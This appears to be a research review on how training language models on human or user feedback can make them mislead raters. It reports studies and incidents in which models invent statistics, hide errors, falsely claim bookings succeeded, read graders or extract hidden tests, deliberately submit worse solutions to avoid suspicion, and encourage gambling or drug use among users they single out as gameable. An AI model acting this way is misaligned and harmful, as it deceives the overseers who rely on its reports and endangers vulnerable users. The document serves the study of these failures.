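Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward measures what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, and establishing it can take several experts with no time limit. The human reward is one person's hurried judgement. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that person, usually a reward model. It inherits the weaknesses of human judgement, so a policy that learns to exploit it may also mislead people. Or the policy may exploit errors that people don't make, as version 12 of Meta's chatbot seems to have done.

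The team chose two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model read a passage and a question, then picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In the programming task, the model wrote a Python solution to a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, which averaged 34.

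For the reading task, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against two reward models in turn. One imitated people's judgements of arguments on this kind of question, and the other was trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators checked code. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the team therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. The correlation between this crude rule and human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and only 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

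Then 35 people hired online and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
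|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. After training, the evaluators in the first column were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort. When the team trained on the oracle reward instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far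 less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The trained reading model invented statistics and picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. It also argued more consistently than the initial model, which sometimes exposed its errors by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with few helper functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program.

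Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but theirs did little better than chance. Their probe may have failed because the model trained on human approval had not internally represented its faulty programs as faulty.

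### A dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reported the reanalysis in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the reading task, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens before the policy received it. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the cut stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have rewarded it for doing so. Training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

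The three researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before it answered. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still did not see reward rise while accuracy fell, as it had originally. The missing text clearly held accuracy back, but the choice of model or prompt also mattered, and the researchers did not separate the effects of those two.

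Wen's team replied that the limits were part of the design, because real evaluators are short of time and information too. This is a reasonable defence of using a weak reward, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But the reward model had less information than the evaluators it stood in for, who had the passage in front of them and could at least look up a quotation. The original paper also did not mention the cuts.

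The repaired experiment doesn't settle the matter either. It covered only one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and those wrong answers might have become more convincing. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not run a corrected version.

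Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than the original title suggests. Training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate when the model cannot find the right answer or gets no credit for finding it. The studies give little reason to expect this when the model has the information it needs and the reward can reflect whether its answer is correct. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the original experiment shows how strongly ordinary training on annotators' ratings elicits the behaviour.

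### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters increasingly judge work they cannot fully see. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands or read dozens of web pages, while the user sees a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards in this situation.

Let *s* be everything that happened during a task and *G*(*s*) its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log file. From it they form a belief *B* about what might have happened, and they rate the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then ends up optimising

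$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

which measures how good the work looks.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The drivers are worth 1 point to the user, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point. Suppose also that an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure.

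| What the agent does | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 5.4 |

Hiding errors looks best to the evaluator, although logging them is worth more. If *r* is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, hiding looks better than logging whenever the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/(5 + *r*). Here *r* is 1, so the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure for logging to look better. If there were no extra penalty, hiding would look better unless the evaluator was certain.

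Lang and colleagues say a policy shows deceptive inflation when it looks better than a reference policy and also makes the evaluator overestimate its work by more on average. They describe a second failure, overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices real value so that the evaluator underestimates its work less.

In their example of overjustification, an agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library worth another 5. A failed attempt loses 1 point. By default the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can request a long report that proves success, but the report annoys the user, which takes away 1 point. If the installation works 80% of the time, trying it is worth 4.8 points on average without the report and 4.0 with it. An evaluator who sees no mention of NumPy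 in the log might think there is only a 30% chance that it was installed. Installing without the report then looks worth 2.0 points and installing with it still looks worth 4.0, so training favours the report. If the evaluator instead puts the chance at 90%, skipping NumPy looks best, because it appears to be worth 5.5 points when it is worth only 1.

The team proves that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, provided that the best policy isn't also one of the best-looking ones and each outcome always produces the same observation. The argument is short. Write *J* for a policy's average true value, *J*_obs for its average apparent value, and *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ for the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it. Then

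$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^{+}-E^{-}$$

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher *J*_obs than the truly best policy but a lower *J*. So it must have a higher *E*⁺, a lower *E*⁻, or both.

In the model, the evaluator's suspicion is fixed. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between appearance and value disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it. A user who keeps finding broken installations behind clean logs will get somewhat closer to that ideal, but a paid annotator who sees only the logs may never do so. The model also leaves out what the agent tells the evaluator about its work, which can be most of the evidence a chatbot user has.

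Like the polished praise in the meal-kit example, deceptive inflation misleads the evaluator about the work without changing their standards.

### How easily ratings move

Raters' beliefs about the system may also affect their choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people partly rate what they expect the system to do next. For example, someone who thinks a self-driving car drives well may prefer the quick route along a cliff, while someone who thinks it drives badly will prefer a longer route that avoids the cliff.

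To test this, they showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then chose between pairs of clips, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. After quality checks, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash gave significantly more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015), but the effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would have a more cautious average than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, leaving ties aside. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

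Mistaken beliefs of this kind can damage training. In a simulated grid with a cliff, an agent that always moved as intended earned an average return of 7.92 when the simulated rater knew this, and 3.49 when the rater wrongly assumed that one move in ten would be random. The researchers recommend showing raters representative examples of the system's behaviour, and they warn that selected examples could steer the ratings. The study shows that raters can be swayed, but it doesn't show that a model learns to do this, because the researchers chose the videos themselves. When developers collect ratings over several rounds, though, raters may form their first impression from the model's own earlier output.

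In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a technique from psychology to test how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They failed to point out the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people never pointed it out. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the other reply as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

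The switch came after the choice, so it didn't alter any rating. Some people may have noticed it and not objected, since a few explanations fitted the reply they had really chosen. Still, many people seem to have such weak preferences about unfamiliar text that they will defend the opposite choice a moment later. Wu cites earlier experiments with photographs of faces in which people carried a switched preference into later choices. If the same happens with AI replies, a product could change its users' next ratings by telling them what they like.

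Wu also reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models on it. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter reward model by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between that model's scores for chosen and rejected replies, while halving the gap for a 2-billion-parameter model took about 33%. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss substantial damage. These reversals were random, so they mostly weakened the signal. If something consistently biased raters towards one kind of reply, training would amplify the bias, as it amplifies a small preference for agreement.

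Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu told 13 AI judges that the reply they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The median judge switched to that reply 91.4% of the time.

### From flattery to tampering

Besides misleading its raters, a model with access to a computer could interfere with the scoring itself, for example by editing a test or reading the grader's code. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training in milder gaming leads to such tampering. According to Wen and colleagues, the experiment used deliberately flawed rewards to steer a model towards known misbehaviour such as sycophancy, and gave the model hidden space for reasoning. Such an experiment can show that flattery may lead to tampering, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers designed the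 rewards to be gamed.

A later experiment suggests that one kind of cheating doesn't always lead to others. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that rewarded cheating on the tests. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only cheating could pass them. On tasks adapted from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on another set of impossible coding tasks and on short writing tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". However, the model already exploited the loopholes in the writing tasks often before this training.

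Some copies of the model had first learned a set of written principles, including a rule never to game an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. The principles had some effect on the writing tasks, which these copies continued to exploit less often than the original did.

Models have also reportedly targeted the grading process when no experiment was designed to teach them to, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several such reports. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately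 worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training searched for or read the grader in up to a third of some tests.

These cases show that capable models sometimes target the scoring process. They provide little evidence about flattery, because the models were doing technical tasks where they could look for the answers or tests, not trying to please a human rater. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may be enough to produce this behaviour, even if the model hasn't first learned to please people.

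### Habits or aims

Whether flattery leads to tampering depends partly on what a model learns from reward. It might learn habits that happened to earn approval, such as praising business plans, which would show up mainly in situations like those in training. Or it might learn to work out what will earn approval and do that. It could then find new methods, such as checking whether the user will look at the cost sheet before deciding whether to mention delivery.

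Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning mainly produces habits. When a robot receives reward for picking up rubbish, the update strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. The robot need not represent the reward or want more of it. Turner concludes that trained agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He also objects to treating reward as a statement of how good an outcome is, since its effect is to reshape the network. On this view, a proof that the best-scoring policy manipulates its raters does not show that training will produce that policy.

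Critics have replied that the argument fits simple training algorithms better than agents that plan. An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions could choose whichever action it expects to score best. Language models are also trained on text about how developers train AI, so a model may already have a concept of a grader and occasionally reason about what one would want. If that reasoning raises its score, training will strengthen it by the mechanism Turner describes, and aiming at the grader could become a habit too.

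Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for this. A model trying to help and a model trying to score well behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, so the team trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader. They did this with invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

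With a version of o3 from late in its training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. Obeying the company's leaders would have produced the opposite pattern, so the model was following the grader. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so more reinforcement learning had made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Across 14 coding evaluations, it also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters such as quotation marks, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

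The team checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party each time. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. This version shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results are hard to explain if models only repeat actions that earned reward before. The two copies had the same training history apart from the documents, and the documents described what the authorities preferred without showing any AI model acting on it. But the results don't refute Turner's claim about what agents value for its own sake, because a model counts as reward-seeking in the test whether it wants approval as an end or as a means to something else. The o3 versions also had no safety training, and the documents may have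 influenced them in ways the researchers didn't intend. For the earlier version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking less common than it was with no documents.

These tests used an automatic grader and mostly coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary conversation, yet reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning. If so, the chatbot that praised the meal-kit plan was probably following a rule of thumb, even if it would aim for a high score when writing code. More training on the same ratings might not remove that aim, because a model that aims for approval gets the same ratings as one that aims to help whenever the raters judge correctly.

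## What do models learn from users' own reactions?

A model trained on annotators' ratings normally has no information about who will rate a reply, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that many annotators share. When users rate replies, the model has their messages and, in many products, notes from earlier chats, so it can learn to treat people differently according to what they reward.

Two controlled experiments tested what models learn in this situation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) usually gave the model clues about what each user was like. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) mostly withheld such clues. Both teams used AI models to play the users.

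### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Most users see only one reply and give it a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or nothing, so their ratings don't compare two replies. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users from 160 new starting points per environment. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the model on these examples with one pass of KTO, then repeated the process with the updated model and new users until the ratings stopped rising. A company that kept retraining its chatbot on its users' latest ratings would be doing much the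 same thing.

Another language model supplied the ratings. It read the conversation and a short description of the user, then scored the latest reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view. In one description, the user wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The researchers call such users gameable because harmful behaviour can win positive feedback from them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never trained on the same one twice and could not memorise replies.

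| Setting | Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drinking | Support for the habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Not mentioning an error | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
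| Advice on risky actions | A user wonders whether to try something such as smoking | The user's good mood after trying it | Leave out the dangers, so that more users try it |
| Politics | A user asks a politically slanted question | Agreement with the user's ideology | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in most settings, although it already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave poor advice about risky actions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem said she was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

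In the booking setting, the model sometimes invented a successful booking. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book. Its instructions stated that users could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it, which may have made these responses easier to learn. But the model mentioned errors less as training continued, even though the instructions stayed the same.

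The speed of the change surprised the researchers, because the best-rated behaviour often contradicted the model's safety training, and under KTO new behaviour arises only through random variation in the replies. Small variations seem to have been enough, since a slightly more indulgent reply earned a slightly better rating and the next round of training started from there. Some habits also carried over to other settings. For example, a model trained only to give advice on risky actions consistently lied about failed bookings.

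### Singling out gameable users

In these first runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this was least realistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so they mixed gameable users with others who wanted the chatbot to discourage the habit. The chatbot received notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on its advice and the others as independent.

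Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It harmed gameable users about as often as when they were a much larger share. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the team argues that the number of gameable users probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if far less than 5% of its training text mentions the city. In a product with a million raters, 2% would be 20,000 people.

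In one variant, the notes said that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, without mentioning gullibility, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. In another variant, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

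Standard tests mostly failed to detect this behaviour. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark changed little even after training on gameable users alone, and did not change at all after therapy training with 2% gameable users. This makes sense because the benchmark questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. In the discussion under the blog post, the team predicted that adding those cues would make the scores much worse. That would be an easy test for a developer who already knew the cue, but few would think to test for a cue such as a favourite colour. The team tried to prevent the behaviour by adding safety data or filtering the training conversations, but this only partly worked.

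### Reasoning that excuses the harm

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. In one test, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose might get him through the week. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that he needed the drug to keep his job and urged him to take it. When the notes said he was open to other ways of managing stress, it wrote about the danger of relapse and suggested exercise or meditation.

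The written reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, and it rarely described exploiting the user openly. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find reasons for what they already want to do. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the man asking about it, yet only one of 20 replies advised him not to take it.

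This is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate, because the prompt pressed the model to keep justifying its goals, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces a reply. Such reasoning is still a practical problem for developers, because someone who reads it may find only concern for the user's welfare.

### When the model cannot see what users want

Zhang and colleagues used RLVER, an existing environment for training empathetic chatbots. It contains 500 profiles of invented people, each with a problem and a private goal. An AI model plays one of these people in a conversation, and the character's final emotion score becomes the chatbot's reward. In 24.6% of the profiles, the person privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong.

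The team trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and varied only the share of these validation-seekers (0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%). They did three runs at each share except 12%, which had one. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several conversations with the same user and reinforces those that score above their average.

They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum about quarrels, which ELEPHANT also uses. The forum had found the poster at fault in half of these posts. A reply counted as endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two AI judges labelled the replies. On 132 sample replies where two human annotators agreed, the AI judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

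The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, and the rate stayed at 34% to 36% in the runs without validation-seekers. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised the rate by 3.1 percentage points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other.

Some test messages ended by asking the model to say directly if the poster was in the wrong, but this request did not measurably limit the rise in endorsement of at-fault posters. Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11.1 points with the request and 12.7 points without it, a difference within the margin of error. The request also had little effect on the original model, lowering its endorsement rate by less than 4 points.

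The change does not seem to be a general side effect of training. Models trained without validation-seekers hardly changed their endorsement rate, however far they drifted from the original model in other ways. When the team replaced the emotion score with a rating from a judge that could not see the user's goal, the gap in endorsement between the 50% and 0% runs shrank only from 17.4 to 13.1 points for at-fault posters who asked for honesty. That judge still read the user's messages, so the user's preference could have influenced its rating.

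### A lower bar with the same eye for fault

A model might endorse more at-fault posters because it has become worse at recognising fault, or because it recognises fault as well as before but endorses people more readily. In the second case, it would endorse more posters overall, whether or not they were at fault, but would still endorse those not at fault more often. A model that could no longer recognise fault at all would endorse both groups at the same rate.

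Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements. Let *H* be the share of not-at-fault posters that the model endorses and *F* the share of at-fault posters. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

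Discrimination, *d*′, measures how differently the model treats posters who were at fault and posters who were not. The threshold, *c*, measures its overall tendency not to endorse posters. The original model endorsed 61% of posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.69 and a *c* of about 0.07.

Raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 percentage points lowered *c*, the model's threshold for endorsing a poster, by 0.46 and raised *d*′, its ability to recognise fault, by 0.12. These figures come from the judge whose ratings showed the smaller effect. With these changes, the original model would endorse about 79% of posters who were not at fault and 50% of those who were. In the other judge's ratings, *c* fell further and *d*′ did not clearly change. Training the model to recognise fault better would therefore not address the problem.

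Standard tests did not detect this change either. ELEPHANT's measure of emotional validation did not rise, because a warm reply counts as validating even if it also points out the poster's fault. Scores on a benchmark of emotional intelligence did not follow the share of validation-seekers.

Some chatbots already released by other groups may have the same problem. Five of the six usable empathy-trained models were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. This is weaker evidence because the released models also differed from their originals in data and training method. Before testing, the team had predicted an increase in two of the models, and only one clearly showed it.

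### Why visible traits lead to targeting

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the model received each user's goal in words. This time it learned to adjust its endorsement to that goal. It endorsed at least 96% of posters whose stated goal was to seek validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less than the original model had.

A simple calculation shows why the two versions differ. Let *q* be the probability that a user wants validation, given everything the model can see. Suppose endorsement raises a validation-seeker's rating by *a* and lowers anyone else's by *b*. The average gain from endorsing is then

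$$q\,a-(1-q)\,b$$

If the user's goal is visible, *q* is close to 1 for validation-seekers and close to 0 for everyone else, so the model scores best by endorsing only the first group. If nothing reveals the goal, *q* is the share of validation-seekers in the population, and the expected gain from endorsement is the same for every user. If endorsement gains *a* = 4 points with a validation-seeker and loses *b* = 1 point with anyone else (invented values), it loses 0.4 points on average when 12% of users want validation but gains 0.23 when 24.6% do. A minority with a strong preference for validation can therefore lead the model to endorse everyone, even when most users would mildly prefer candour.

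RLVER comes close to the hidden case, because a user's first message gave little indication of their goal. Even when users wanted reflection or analysis, the share of conversations in which the model endorsed them rose from 71% to 92% during training. By the same calculation, endorsement should fall when nobody wants validation, but it stayed level in the runs without validation-seekers. This is probably because the model rarely challenged anyone during training, so few challenging replies could be reinforced.

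Many products probably fall between the two cases, because a long conversation gives some evidence, but not proof, of what a person wants. Williams and colleagues tested a variant like this, in which they gave both groups identical opening messages. The model targeted gameable users but also harmed some others by mistake. The two teams' results differ on whether an arbitrary label is enough for targeting. Favourite colours were enough in the therapy setting. Zhang and colleagues tried a meaningless tag in a single run and found no targeting, but the model in that run had settled into a different way of earning reward, so the result is weak evidence.

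### Simulated users and small models

Neither experiment used real users in training. Williams and colleagues respond that their result requires only a small minority of real users to resemble the gameable ones, since the model learns to find them. They argue that such people probably exist, because some users like having their views confirmed and many rate a reply before its harmful effects appear. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study with human evaluators, but that study is weaker support now that a reanalysis has cast doubt on its reading task.

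The argument from a small minority is a fairly strong case that targeting could happen. How easily it would happen depends on how consistent real ratings are. A simulated overspender rewards affirmation every time because it is instructed to, whereas real people rate replies irregularly and for many reasons. Real feedback can still be gamed. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's chatbots typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Partly for this reason, they judged models of users' reactions too easy to game for direct reinforcement learning.

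Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative and more uniformly positive in their feedback. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that in logs of real ChatGPT conversations, users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after the chatbot challenged their position and 8.2% of the time after it endorsed their position. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, because it tended to dispute whatever it judged false, even when the chatbot agreed with the simulated user. This could make flattery less rewarding in a simulation than with real users. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer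 to real users.

The best evidence from real people comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to replies to their own messages. Two years later, 530 of those people compared the fine-tuned model with other models in a blind test. They preferred it to the original, but the fine-tuned model was also more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Real users' ratings can therefore push a model towards flattery, although nothing in this study resembled encouraging drug use.

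The same study gives some reason to doubt that models would easily target individuals. Kirk and colleagues trained another version that learned a separate code for each person from that person's ratings, and people liked it only slightly more than the version trained on everyone's ratings together. Roughly 45 ratings per person may have been too few to learn much about anyone. Targeting a recognisable group, as in the therapy experiment, needs much less data from each member. When GPT-4o played the same participants, it reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements poorly, so simulations may be more reliable about the average effect of training than about how particular people would respond.

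The effect of model size is easier to test. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half the users in each setting were gameable.

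Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting, but more in the advice and politics settings. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference between therapy and advice to the cues in each setting. The therapy prompt identified the model as a therapy chatbot and explicitly described the user's vulnerability, and larger models responded to these cues more cautiously. In the advice setting, gameable users could be recognised only by their validation-seeking writing style, which larger models were better at detecting and exploiting.

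Safety training seems to account for the larger models' caution in therapy. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chatbots. The protection was also hard to judge in advance, as a 4-billion-parameter model showed no sign of exploitation for the first half of its training, then became more exploitative than the two smaller models in its family. These results give little reason to assume that a larger model would be safe, but all the models tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

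### Pleasing users or changing them

In most of these results, the models learned to exploit wishes that people had before the conversation began. The gambler already wanted encouragement, the traveller already disliked errors, and the validation-seekers in RLVER already wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. For this reason, Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", a term they think better suits deeper and more lasting changes to a user, such as to their preferences or values.

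The advice setting comes closest to showing a model that gains by changing people. A simulated user begins unsure whether to try something risky. After the chatbot's first reply, another AI model estimates the probability that the user will go ahead, and the simulation randomly picks the outcome using that probability. Users who try it report a good experience, and their better mood can raise their next rating. Training scores the whole conversation, so the first reply also gets credit for that later rating. The setting therefore had an influence incentive, since the model could raise its reward by changing what the user did. After training, the model left out the dangers, and many more users took the risk.

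The researchers acknowledge that their setup is unrealistic because the harmful action always turns out well. They suggest that a model could instead learn which users would enjoy the action in the short term and encourage only them. Some users may also have liked the encouraging first reply for its own sake, which could also explain the result. Training another copy of the model with credit only for each reply's immediate rating would show how much of the effect came from the later rating.

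Even in this setting, users kept the same standard for judging replies. Their instructions were to rate replies by how they felt, and the chatbot changed only how they felt. That change did not last, because each conversation ended after two turns and the next round used new users. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not rise significantly above the level in the short ones. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective over longer conversations. Unlike the woman with the meal kits, no simulated user in either experiment came back with later requests.

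## Does the feedback loop operate in products people use?

Users return to real products, which makes a three-step feedback loop possible. Companies train models on users' reactions, the models' behaviour changes users, and the changed users approve of that behaviour more. Companies have documented the first step, and researchers have measured the second in short experiments with real people. The evidence for the third is indirect, and no published study appears to have followed the same users through all three steps.

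### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week at the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, from 29 April 2025, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI published a longer account of what had changed in training.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, and their relative weights affect the result. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals, but it also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account compares versions with and without the thumbs signal,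 so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

Before release, the model did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live A/B test, which gives different users different versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check their impressions against. It released the update because the users' signals were positive. The live test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

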